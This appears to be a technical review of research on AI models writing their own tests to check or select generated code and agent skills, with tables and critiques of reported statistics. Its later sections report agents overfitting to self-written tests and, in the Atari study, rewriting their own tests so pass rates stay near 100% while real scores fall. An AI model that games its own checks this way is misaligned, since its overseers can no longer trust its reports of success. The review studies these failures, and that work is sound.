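*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) criticised another of Huang and colleagues' measures, which counted every test that passed on the faulty program as misled. A faulty program behaves correctly on most inputs, so most such tests are valid. Zhao and colleagues counted a test as misled only if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one. By this definition, 6% of the tests that passed on faulty code were misled.

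One experiment tested 11 models on 318 methods (functions belonging to a class) with real bugs from open-source Java projects. When a model saw the faulty version, 3.84% of its tests were misled and 2.98% exposed the bug. When it saw the corrected version, 0.46% were misled and 8.51% exposed the bug. This comparison shows the size of the effect, but showing models the corrected version isn't a usable method because that version isn't available in practice.

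Models that wrote a larger share of bug-exposing tests when shown corrected code also wrote a larger share of misled tests when shown faulty code (correlation 0.72). Understanding code better may therefore make a model better at copying the code's faults. Huang and colleagues had found no strong relationship between coding ability and the harm done by incorrect code, but they used a different measure and older models.

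These Java methods came without a separate task description, so Zhao and colleagues had the model write one from the faulty code. The model then wrote tests from the description without seeing the code. The next table shows the share of methods with at least one test that exposed the bug and the share with at least one misled test.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Bug exposed | Misled |
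|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 14% | 20% |
| Faulty code and the model's description | 16% | 19% |
| The model's description only | 23% | 15% |
| Description written after a search for likely bugs | 27% | 13% |

The description helped little while the code was still visible, which agrees with the poor results for summaries in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments. Without the code, detection rose from 14% to 27%, about the same improvement as in their study, although the programs, language and models were different.

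A description can also preserve the original bug. Two people inspected 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after searching for likely bugs. They found that 48 preserved the bug, 198 described the correct behaviour and 72 did neither. Half of the 48 led to misled tests, compared with 7% of the others.

### Misreading the task twice

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested programs against test cases written by the same model. It used 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder and four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Models passed their own cases up to 40% more often than the official ones. On some of the hardest problems, a model that solved none of them according to the official cases could still pass all of its own cases.

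A higher pass rate suggests that the wrong expected outputs often match what the wrong programs produce, or that the inputs are too easy to expose the programs' faults. If the expected outputs had been wrong at random, pass rates would have fallen because the models' programs would have failed those tests.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues separated these explanations by having the models supply only the inputs and taking the expected outputs from a correct solution. Pass rates then exceeded the official ones by at most 5%. Badly chosen inputs therefore seem to matter much less than wrong expected outputs.

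The separation isn't perfect, though, because the inputs changed too. For the second set, the models wrote programs that generated random inputs. The published prompt specifies 50 inputs of different sizes, including some close to the problem's limits. A model that has to work out each answer itself will tend to choose small inputs, which can't expose a program that is too slow. This may explain some of the difference between 40% and 5%, which are both maxima rather than averages.

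The models' own test cases still caught some faults, since the models' programs did not pass all of them. But when the models judged whether test cases were correct, most of their mistakes on their own cases came from accepting wrong ones.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites for software projects from the specification alone. The researchers ran each suite on a correct program written by a person and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request. Youden's index is negative when suites pass wrong programs more often than correct ones.

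| Model | Suites passing the correct program | Suites failing the model's wrong programs | Youden's index | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | −0.31 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 0.04 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | −0.19 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 0.26 | 20 |

Fable 5's test suites rejected the correct human program in 44% of cases and Fable 5's own wrong programs in only 13%. This pattern would appear if Fable 5 misread the specification in the same way when writing the programs and the tests, because a program with that mistake would be more likely to pass than a correct one. A correct human program can also fail for harmless reasons, such as conventions the specification doesn't mention.

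The rate for wrong programs is uncertain because it comes from only a few projects, and for Fable 5 its 95% interval runs from 1% to 29%. The two rates also cover different sets of projects. GLM-5.2's suites caught most of its wrong programs, so the frequency of shared errors varied between models.

### Programs that fail together

A second program could supply expected values for testing the first. This works only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake. In the 1970s, engineers proposed a related method in which several teams write the same program and the majority output is used. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that even programs written by separate people often failed on the same inputs.

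In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with 12 models, 224 contest problems, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining faulty programs failed the same further tests.

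Two faulty programs will share some failures by chance. If each fails 3 of 10 tests, chance alone gives an average of 0.9 shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues subtracted the number of shared failures expected by chance from the actual number, then divided the difference by its standard deviation. The resulting score averaged 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain.

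On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average score was 3.39. But the score increases with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. Converted into ordinary correlations, the two averages are roughly 0.68 and, for edge cases, 0.77, so failures on edge cases were only somewhat more alike.

The calculation also assumes that all tests in a group are equally hard, but two programs may fail the same test simply because it is hard. Such failures make one program just as poor a check on the other as any other shared failures, because an independent answer would be most useful on hard inputs.

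Majority voting improved reliability only slightly. Reliability, the share of problems on which every test passed, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The next table shows the gain from five programs as a share of the gain expected if programs failed independently.

| What the five programs had in common | Same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
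| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but it did not beat using the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS on its own reached 0.98.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem about connecting values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of using only totals, such as the grid's size, and ignoring the layout. In a passing matrix, these programs would appear to have 16 kinds of error, which can help CodeT's rule but makes the errors look more independent than they are.

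#### Wrong answers across model families

Studies of multiple-choice questions also found that models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. On one set of these questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between them.

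In that study, more accurate models shared errors more often, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The studies measure different things: one counts identical wrong answers, and the other counts failures on the same test, which can have different causes and outputs.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

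*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. All four models got six of these questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude often gave their shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample was too small to show that they agreed more than chance would predict.

Multiple-choice questions make agreement easy because they offer only a few wrong answers. A program that returns a long list can be wrong in many more ways, so these percentages can't be carried over to generated tests.

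### Separating the author from the checker

Writing the tests before the program, or at least without seeing it, has the best support. It raised detection for all five models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study. They did not examine what happens when a model then writes its program to pass those tests, which can carry an error from the tests into the program.

A new session helps with test writing mainly because it leaves out the program. In the same study, detection fell by 13.2 points when a new session included the faulty program and by 11.7 points when the program was part of the earlier conversation. A new session therefore brought no benefit when the program was pasted into it.

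Reviewing finished work may be different, since the reviewer has to see it. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed its work in a new session did better than one that reviewed it twice in the session that produced it. The second review in the same session brought no clear improvement. The reviews in the two conditions were also in different languages, which may explain part of the difference. OpenSkill also runs its verifier in an isolated session.

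#### Expected values from another source

If a trusted program already exists, it can supply the expected values. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied one such case, in which a model has to repair an old program whose behaviour changes under a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Running the old program on the old version gives the right output for any input where the behaviour should stay the same.

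In the main experiments, models built repairs from a fixed menu of code fragments, so the researchers could also check every possible repair. Tests with only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input that the researchers based on the release notes reduced this to 6.5%. When up to three inputs came instead from GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that saw the release notes but not the program, the tests accepted 7.0%.

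Tests with reliable expected values are of little use if their inputs don't trigger the fault. In a further experiment, models wrote complete programs instead of choosing fragments. For gpt-oss-20b, adding the researchers' extra input reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 51.7% to 11.4%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were much harder to catch, and the extra input reduced the share accepted only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

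Most new tasks have no old program that can supply expected values. These values can be taken from the written specification instead. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that this improved fault detection in model-written code, but detection was still unreliable. The researchers concluded that people still have to check the expected values.

#### A different model as checker

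The repair experiments partly test whether a different model makes a better checker. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran test inputs written by each of four models on the wrong repairs from all four. On the 21 tasks where every model supplied at least one valid input, the tests accepted 16.1% of wrong repairs when the same model wrote the tests and the repair, and 18.7% when different models did.

The ability of the model that wrote the tests seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the repair. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs caught all of its own wrong repairs, while the three weaker models' inputs missed 20% to 40% of them. But for gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b-a3b, the model's own inputs missed more of its wrong repairs than any other model's inputs did, so the averages may hide some shared errors. There were only 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model, and the researchers planned this comparison after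 seeing the other results.

The comparison also covers only the choice of inputs, because all the expected values came from the old program. A different model may be more useful for supplying the expected values, where the evidence for copying and repeated misreading is strongest.

The evidence is clearer for combining test inputs from several models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that merged sets of inputs were better than one model's inputs at identifying wrong programs written by human contestants. The expected outputs again came from a correct solution.

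A different model's apparent advantage can also be a measurement error. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) tested whether a model from another provider could catch more of the deliberately altered programs that earlier tests had missed. The first analysis found a very large effect, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Almost all of it came from an unnoticed output limit that had cut off the wordier model's replies.

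## Experiments on picking the best candidate with self-built checks

A proxy that is often wrong can still be useful for choosing among candidates. To measure this, researchers have a model write several candidates for each task, use the proxy to pick one, and run the hidden grader on that pick. They then compare three numbers: the accuracy of a random pick, the accuracy of the proxy's pick, and the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest accuracy possible. If these are 20%, 35% and 60%, the proxy closes 15 points of the 40-point gap between random and perfect picking, or about 38%.

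Published results often omit the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, which makes a proxy hard to judge. Raising accuracy from 20% to 35% closes 94% of the gap to perfect selection if that share was 36%, but only 21% of the gap if it was 90%.

### Gains from better selection rules

Chen and colleagues compared B4 mainly with CodeT, which had done better than the earlier rules. In tests with five models and three benchmarks, B4's average advantage over the strongest earlier rule was up to 12%. In the hardest settings, where few programs were correct, its advantage was up to 50% over that rule and up to 246% over random choice. These are relative gains, so they can look large when accuracy is low. If a random program were correct 5% of the time, a 246% gain would raise accuracy to 17.3%.

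In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later reran CodeT on four benchmarks with 1,345 programming problems. For each problem, a model wrote 16 programs and its own tests. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a random program was correct 19.0% of the time, the program that passed the most tests (MaxPass) 22.1%, and CodeT's choice 22.9%. With the 14B version, the figures were 23.9%, 33.2% and 34.3%.

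CodeT beat MaxPass by only about one point at both model sizes. Model size mattered more, with MaxPass gaining 3.1 points over random choice with the 7B model and 9.3 with the 14B model. One likely reason is test quality, since 14.6% of the 7B model's tests were correct, compared with 32.4% of the 14B model's. At B4's default error rates, counting passes requires one in seven tests (14.3%) to be correct, which the 7B model barely exceeds, although its real error rates may differ.

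### Revising programs and tests together

CoSPlay tries to improve the tests before using them to choose. The model first sketches several ways of solving the problem and lists how each could go wrong. Half of the test inputs target these weaknesses, and the other half are random. The model works out the expected output for each input four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three of the answers agree. It then runs all the programs on all the tests and repeats these steps for up to five rounds:

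1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Rewrite the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that no program passes. This test may share an error with the programs that pass it.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all of them pass, and have the model revise the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or none does.

As its last step, CoSPlay picks the program that passes the most tests. If several are tied, it runs them on new inputs and picks one from the largest group whose outputs match.

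| | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 14B model, before | 14B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 14.6% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 77.6% |
| Average program | 19.0% | 23.3% | 23.9% | 30.8% |
| Chosen program | 22.1% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 42.0% |

The last row combines two effects, because CoSPlay improves both the programs and the choice among them. To separate them, Hu and colleagues used each set of tests to choose among programs from the unmodified 7B model. The chosen program was correct 22.1% of the time with that model's original tests and 31.3% of the time with the revised tests. Switching to the revised programs as well added only 1.3 points before tie-breaking, so most of the 7B model's improvement came from better tests.

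In the same comparison, the best set of tests from any model selected a correct program on 34.1% of the problems, so at least that share had a correct program among the candidates. The original tests gained 3.1 points out of a possible 15.1 or more, which is at most about a fifth of the possible improvement.

In Cai's archive of CoSPlay results, 42% of the matrices contained a revised program that passed all the held-out tests, which gives an estimate of how often the best available choice would succeed. If those results came from the 7B model, CoSPlay's final choice closed about half the gap between 23% and 42%.

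A high share of correct tests does not guarantee good choices. On CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, 85.0% of the 7B model's revised tests were correct, but using them to choose among the unmodified model's programs gave a correct one only 13.3% of the time. This is probably partly because few of the programs were correct, as a random one was correct 5.0% of the time. Keeping only tests on which the model's answers agree also favours tests with easy inputs, which wrong programs are more likely to pass.

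The second step has a related weakness. If only two of the 16 programs are correct and only they pass a certain test, CoSPlay treats that test as suspicious and rewrites it, even though it may be the one that identifies the correct programs. The method works best when correct programs are fairly common. Hu and colleagues expect it to fail when a model is too weak for the problems, because wrong tests then dominate, and to help very strong models little, because their new programs and tests are no better than the ones they replace. On a smaller set of problems, CoSPlay raised the accuracy of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 only from 65.7% to 68.2%, although on CodeForces it rose from 39.3% to 50.0%.

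#### Anchoring the tests to public examples

*BACE* also revises programs and tests together, but it supplements the passing matrix with the worked examples in the task description. It treats these examples as tests that are certainly correct, called anchors, and rules out any program that fails one. Each generated test starts with a 20% probability of being correct, which rises when programs that pass the anchors also pass that test.

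The effect of a test result depends on how credible the test is. With BACE's settings, passing a test that is 90% likely to be correct multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 4.4, while failing it multiplies them by 0.11. For a new test at 20%, the factors are only 1.17 and 0.95. If a test's probability falls below about 16%, passing it counts against the program. (BACE can also scale down these updates to keep its early beliefs from becoming too firm.)

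When two programs pass exactly the same tests, BACE searches for an input on which their outputs differ, using an input-generating script written by the model. It then adds two tests with this input, each with one of the outputs as the correct answer. At most one of these tests can be right, and later results should show which.

The next table shows how much each part contributed on 37 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. All methods used GPT-OSS-120B, and the figures are averages of three runs.

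| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program | 26.1% |
| Choose a program that passes the anchors | 29.7% |
| Among these, choose the one that passes the most generated tests | 33.3% |
| Revise programs using the anchors | 41.4% |
| Revise programs using the anchors and fixed generated tests | 44.1% |
| Revise both programs and tests | 49.6% |

Only the first three rows measure selection. The generated tests added 3.6 points to the anchors' result, or 1.3 problems out of 37, which is less than the 5.6-point standard deviation between runs. Most of the total improvement came from revising the programs, and the anchors alone were enough for much of it. On all 80 problems in the study, BACE raised the share solved from 57.5% to 72.5%.

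### Comparing candidates in pairs

A model can also choose between two programs without writing a complete test. Suppose two programs meant to find the second-largest distinct value in a list return 3 and 5 for [5, 5, 3]. The model only has to decide which answer is right. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) selects a program using two kinds of pairwise question, called membership and equivalence queries. If the model answers every query correctly, the method is guaranteed to find the correct program. If the model sometimes errs, the chance of success still has a lower bound. The method did 13.0% better on average than the best earlier one and improved the single-answer accuracy of models with strong reasoning by an average of 24.0%.

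Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, tested whether a model judges its own candidates better in pairs than one at a time. The model reads two candidates and scores each from 1 to 10. The candidate with the higher score wins, and larger margins carry more weight, so a 9 to 3 win counts as 0.67 and a 6 to 5 win as 0.11. Each candidate is first compared with at least two others. Later comparisons pair candidates with similar results, as in a Swiss chess tournament. The final choice is the candidate with the highest weighted share of wins.

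The clearest test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue and then judged them. When judging, it saw only the issue and the patches and could not run any code.

| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| First patch | 26.3% |
| Highest score when judged alone | 28.3% |
| Best result in pairwise comparisons | 33.3% |

Taking the first patch is equivalent to choosing one at random, so pairwise comparison gained 7 points, or 21 issues, over random choice. Calculating how much of the gap to perfect selection this closed would require the share of issues with at least one correct patch. On LiveCodeBench, the gain was largest on hard problems, where GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9% with 48 comparisons to choose among 16 programs.

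Scoring candidates separately often produces ties. In one example, 12 of 16 programs received the maximum score, and the program chosen from them was too slow. Ties may also explain the small gain on SWE-bench Lite. In three published examples where separate scoring failed, it chose the first patch and ranked most of the others in the order the model had written them.

Pairwise comparison may do better partly because it gives each candidate more scores. With 48 comparisons among 16 candidates, each candidate receives six scores on average, compared with one when judged alone. Singh and colleagues also compared the methods using 64 model calls each, and a small Qwen model reached about 45% with pairs and 33% with separate scores. But the separate method used half of its calls to write more candidates, so a better control would average several separate scores for the same candidates.

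Pairwise comparison can also favor patches that only look thorough. For one Django issue, the model ranked a small, correct patch below one that changed two files and broke something else. In another case, the comparison helped the model notice a wrongly indented line, an error that running the code would have revealed immediately.

None of these results required labels, but V1 also includes a training method that does. It trains a model on 24,000 programming problems with trusted tests and uses the test results to reward both the programs and the pairwise scores. The trained model reached 53.9% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score candidates separately. This improvement belongs to degree (e) of the access levels, full labels during training, so it provides little evidence about models that build evaluators without labels.

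### Tests that reproduce a reported bug

Software repair, unlike writing a new program, starts with faulty code that can be used to check generated tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) has a model read the bug report and write tests for the correct behaviour. The system admits a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, since a test that already passes cannot show that the bug is gone. A patch's score is the share of admitted tests that pass with the patch applied. The score can be set to zero if the patch breaks a check that passed before.

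Take the shop that should ship orders of 50 euros or more free but has a program that charges 5 euros for an order of exactly 50. The rule treats four possible tests as follows:

| Order | Expected charge | Test is correct | Result on unrepaired code | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 0 | yes | fails | yes |
| 60 euros | 0 | yes | passes | no |
| 50 euros | 5 euros | no | passes | no |
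| 40 euros | 0 | no | fails | yes |

The rule excludes the second test, which is correct but irrelevant to the bug. It also excludes the third, which copies the program's mistake.

The rule can't exclude the fourth test, which fails for the wrong reason. A correct repair passes only one of the two admitted tests and scores 50%, while a patch that makes shipping free for everyone passes both and scores 100%. Existing tests might catch that patch, but only if they include a small order.

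The rule of keeping only tests that fail on the unrepaired code can even lower the share of correct tests. Suppose a model writes six correct tests, two of which expose the bug, and four wrong ones, three of which fail on the unrepaired code. The rule keeps two correct tests and three wrong ones, so the share of correct tests falls from 60% to 40%, though the remaining correct tests are more useful because they expose the bug.

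Sengupta's system rejects tests that time out or contain syntax errors, and a model checks whether each failure matches the symptom in the report. The system keeps tests that fail because of a missing import, since the missing import may be the reported bug. The symptom check could have caught the fourth test, unless the model misread the report the same way again.

Sengupta also argues that a faulty test can make a good patch look worse but can never make a wrong patch count as correct. This is true if a patch has to pass every test and at least one good test would reject the wrong patch. If the faulty test is the only one, a wrong patch with the same error can pass. Sengupta acknowledges in the paper's discussion of limitations that wrong patches can pass the self-written tests.

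#### The trial on 52 tasks

Sengupta tried the method on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, almost all from Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. The full system solved 28 tasks with GLM 5.2 and 34 with GPT-5.5. A control with the same surrounding software but none of the added mechanisms solved 24 and 29, respectively.

The full system combined eight mechanisms, including a search over small edits and automatic repair of edits that could not be applied. These totals therefore can't show how much the self-written tests helped. Separate runs with GPT-5.5 give some indication:

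| Configuration | Tasks solved out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Control | 29 |
| Self-written tests only | 32 |
| One method of learning which strategy instructions to use | 34 |
| Full system | 34 |
| Mechanism that accepted no changes | 36 |

The last row shows how much chance can affect the results. The mechanism tested there was supposed to approve changes to the agent's software but never approved any, so the run was in effect a second control. It solved seven more tasks than the first control, which is more than the five-task gain attributed to the full system. Each configuration ran only once, so the three-task gain from self-written tests could easily be chance.

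The trial also provides little evidence about choosing between finished patches. The agent used its tests to revise a patch while working on it, and a mechanism meant to choose between two attempts never produced a second attempt. The logs show that the full system ran tests about 50% more often than the control. Sengupta says the quantity to report is agreement between the self-written and hidden tests. This can't be determined from the number of solved tasks, because an agent can solve a task even if its own test was wrong or missing.

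### Choosing models with a self-made validation set

Agents that do machine learning face a similar choice when they have trained several models and may submit only one. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Agents can check whether their file of predictions is valid, but they don't see its score. They can instead set aside part of the labelled training data, called a validation split, and pick the model that does best on it.

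This proxy has an advantage over generated tests because its expected answers come from the competition rather than the agent. Its scores can still be misleading by chance. If ten models are equally good and each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An agent that picks the top-scoring model will then overestimate how good it is, but the choice does no harm because the other models are no better.

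Picking the model with the highest score can go wrong when the models were tested on different splits, because a model that scores 91% on an easy split may be worse than one that scores 88% on a hard split. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared the submission with the best validation score to the one with the best hidden test score. The gap between them was a problem mainly for methods whose attempts shared little information.

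The paper's untested hypothesis is that this happens because independent attempts each design their own split, while a single working session uses the same one throughout. If so, the gap should grow with the number of different splits, not just with the number of submissions. In one remedy the paper examined, the surrounding software creates a fixed split at the start, so the agent cannot design its own evaluator.

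Better selection also helps little when the candidates are nearly equal. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents trained a model and had to decide which saved version to submit. Claude Opus 5.5 tested versions on 56 tasks it had set aside and submitted step 98 instead of the last, step 111. GPT-6.1 Sol used 26 tasks and chose update 60 of 81. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version, and its result was within the noise of the others. It then tested that version on 117 unused tasks, and the version solved 79, compared with 40 for the untrained model. A set of 26 tasks is large enough to detect an improvement of that size. But at a success rate of about two thirds, its standard error is about 9 points, too large to reliably separate versions that differ by a few points.

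## Agents that refine their work against their own tests

A selector chooses among finished candidates. An agent can also use its tests earlier, by revising one candidate until it passes all of them. Each failed test gives the agent a hint about what to change. But the revisions also fit the candidate to the tests' mistakes and gaps.

OpenSkill, CoEvoSkills and a third system, reSolve, use this method to write skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, usually with scripts, that an agent reads before attempting a task. All three systems write skills for one task at a time, and their developers tested them on SkillsBench, a set of more than 80 tasks in areas such as finance, health and software. SkillsBench uses hidden tests to check the files an agent produces.

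### The loop in OpenSkill

OpenSkill, by Yan and colleagues, works as follows:

1. A research agent searches the web for background knowledge about the task. A filter removes the benchmark's name from every query, so that the search doesn't lead to the official answers.
2. A second search collects facts for checking the work. These include values that can be worked out by hand, known properties of public datasets, ways to cross-check a result with another tool, and published examples with known outputs.
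3. The main agent writes one to four skills and runs them to produce the task's output files.
4. A separate session of the same model writes up to 60 tests with exact expected values. It sees the task, the collected facts and the output files, but not the main agent's conversation or code.
5. If a test fails, the main agent receives a report with possible causes. A small model decides whether the problem is a bug or missing knowledge, and missing knowledge triggers another search. The main agent then revises the skills and produces the files again.
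6. The loop ends when every test passes or after three revisions. OpenSkill keeps the last version, even if an earlier one passed more tests.
7. Five fresh agent runs use the finished skills, and the hidden grader scores the results.

For example, if a task uses a public dataset known to have 150 rows, a test can check that the agent's output has 150 rows. This kind of fact doesn't depend on how the model interprets the task.

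OpenSkill raised Claude Opus 4.6's average score on SkillsBench from 25.5% without skills to 43.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%. These gains include the effects of both the web research and the tests.

OpenSkill contradicts itself about whether the hidden grader is used before the end. It states that the loop never calls the grader, but also that the verifier receives a single pass-or-fail bit from the grader when writing deeper tests. The second statement may be left over from CoEvoSkills, which works this way and shares two authors with OpenSkill. If the statement is accurate, OpenSkill belongs at degree (c) of access to the grader instead of degree (b).

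### How often the tests agreed with the grader

Yan and colleagues compared the final verdict of the self-written tests with that of the hidden grader on 84 tasks.

| | Hidden grader passes | Hidden grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written tests pass | 33 (39.3%) | 25 (29.8%) | 58 |
| Self-written tests fail | 8 (9.5%) | 18 (21.4%) | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

Of the 58 candidates that passed the tests, 33 were correct, a precision of 56.9%. Since 48.8% of all candidates were correct (41 of 84), passing the tests raised the chance that a candidate was correct by only 8 percentage points. The tests accepted 33 of the 41 correct candidates, a true positive rate (which the paper calls recall) of 80.5%. They also accepted 25 of the 43 wrong candidates, a false acceptance rate of about 58%. Youden's index, the difference between these two rates, is 0.22.

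A failed test was more informative than a pass. Only 8 of the 26 rejected candidates (31%) were correct, 18 points below the base rate.

Yan and colleagues report a statistically significant association between the tests' verdicts and the grader's (p = 0.035). They conclude that the tests track the true outcomes closely enough to guide skill writing without the grader. But the significance test only shows that the verdicts are probably related. The tests agreed with the grader on 60.7% of tasks, while always predicting failure would have matched the grader on 51.2%.

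Some of the disagreement may have causes other than flawed tests. The tests check files that the main agent produced while writing the skills, while the grader checks files from fresh runs that use the finished skills. If a fresh agent misapplies a good skill, the result counts as a false acceptance. It is also unclear how many of the five runs had to succeed. Yan and colleagues write that a reward above zero requires every test to pass in all runs. But the average reward of 43.6% is lower than the 48.8% of tasks with a reward above zero, which suggests that some tasks succeeded in only some of their runs.

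#### The 33 disagreements

Most of the 25 false acceptances were at least partly right:

| Type of false acceptance | Tasks | Average accuracy on the official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 12 | 81% |
| Well-formed output with wrong content | 11 | 52% |
| Wholly wrong | 2 | 0% |

The near misses failed because the grader gives no credit unless every official test passes. In the second group, the self-written tests mostly checked the format and whether numbers fell within plausible ranges, so a correctly structured file with wrong numbers could pass. The two completely wrong outputs came from a chemical similarity search and a code translation task, where the verifier lacked the domain knowledge to write useful tests.

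If the 12 near misses counted as correct, precision would rise to 45 of 58, or 78%. The base rate would probably rise too, because some of the rejected candidates may also have been near misses.

Three of the eight false rejections came from overly strict tests. These candidates passed 89% to 97% of the self-written tests but failed one or two on edge cases that the official tests don't cover. In the other five, writing or running the tests failed completely. These were mostly unusual tasks, such as security patches, build repairs and formal proofs, which don't suit Python tests.

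### Coverage without agreement

Yan and colleagues also report that for 120 of 135 official tests (88.9%), OpenSkill had written at least one test with the same purpose, such as checking that a file exists or that a number is accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the matches, using 15 randomly chosen tasks. The unmatched official tests were mainly checks against cheating and judgements about content that require expert knowledge.

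This high coverage can coexist with a false acceptance rate of 58%, partly because the grader requires every test to pass. The 15 tasks have an average of nine official tests each. If OpenSkill had an independent 11.1% chance of missing each test's purpose, it would cover all nine on only about 35% of tasks. On the rest, a candidate could fail an official test that had no counterpart in OpenSkill's suite.

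Two tests can also have the same purpose but give different verdicts. In one task from CoEvoSkills, an agent had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. The self-written test accepted any period within 1% of the verifier's own estimate, while the hidden test required a match to five decimal places. For a period of about 3.24 days, the first test allows an error of about 47 minutes and the second an error of about a second. Both check the accuracy of the period, so a comparison of purposes would probably count the hidden test as covered.

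A test with a wrong expected value would still count toward coverage, so coverage shows that the verifier identified what to check, but not that it had the right answer or the required precision. The number of tests doesn't show this either. OpenSkill wrote a median of 3.4 times as many tests as the official suites contain, but most of the extra tests checked formats, data types and boundary values.

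### When more revision makes the work worse

Yan and colleagues varied the number of revision rounds on SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning tasks such as identifying a spy. With Claude Opus 4.6, the score peaked at three rounds:

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 81.6% |
| Up to 3 rounds | 82.7% |
| Up to 5 rounds | 79.9% |
| Up to 10 rounds | 78.0% |

The agent did worse with five or ten rounds of revision than without any skill. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the later revisions suited the self-written tests but not the real task. Chance may also play a part, because scores on one of the six subtasks move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has only 40 questions.

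The loop stops once all tests pass, so a higher revision limit only affects skills that are still failing after three revisions. Some of these may be failing because a test is wrong. The agent can then pass only by making its work wrong too, and OpenSkill keeps that last version.

The tests still had some value on SocialMaze. With skills written from the model's memory alone, the agent scored 74.5%, well below its score without skills. Adding web research raised this to 80.6%, and adding the tests instead raised it to 80.8%. Neither addition alone beat the score without skills, but adding both beat it by 1.1 points.

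Revision is also risky when most first drafts are already correct. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that revising programs against self-written tests worked poorly on the easy problems of HumanEval and MBPP but showed promise on harder contest problems. They attribute the poor results to the tests' wrong verdicts. These matter more on easy problems because more of the rejected programs are likely to be correct. For example, GPT-4o's first drafts passed HumanEval's tests 92% of the time. If its own tests rejected 20% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones, they would reject about 18 correct programs and 6 wrong ones out of 100 drafts, so three quarters of the revisions would start from a program that needed no change.

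#### Rewriting the tests along with the work

An agent that can edit its own tests may lose track of its real performance. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and its tests. The final programs for all 35 combinations of model and game scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in the actual games. Six of those 15 were Pong programs, which were only slightly worse than random because random play in Pong scores close to the minimum.

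In one run of the game Breakout, the true score fell from 17.6 to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%. Guo and colleagues tried a rule that allowed only stricter tests, but it lowered the final score for four of six models.

A hidden comparison worked better. It runs the new and current programs in the real game under hidden conditions, rejects the new one if it is clearly worse, and gives the agent only the verdict. This raised the average final score for all six models. Showing the agent the numerical scores too never helped and often did harm.

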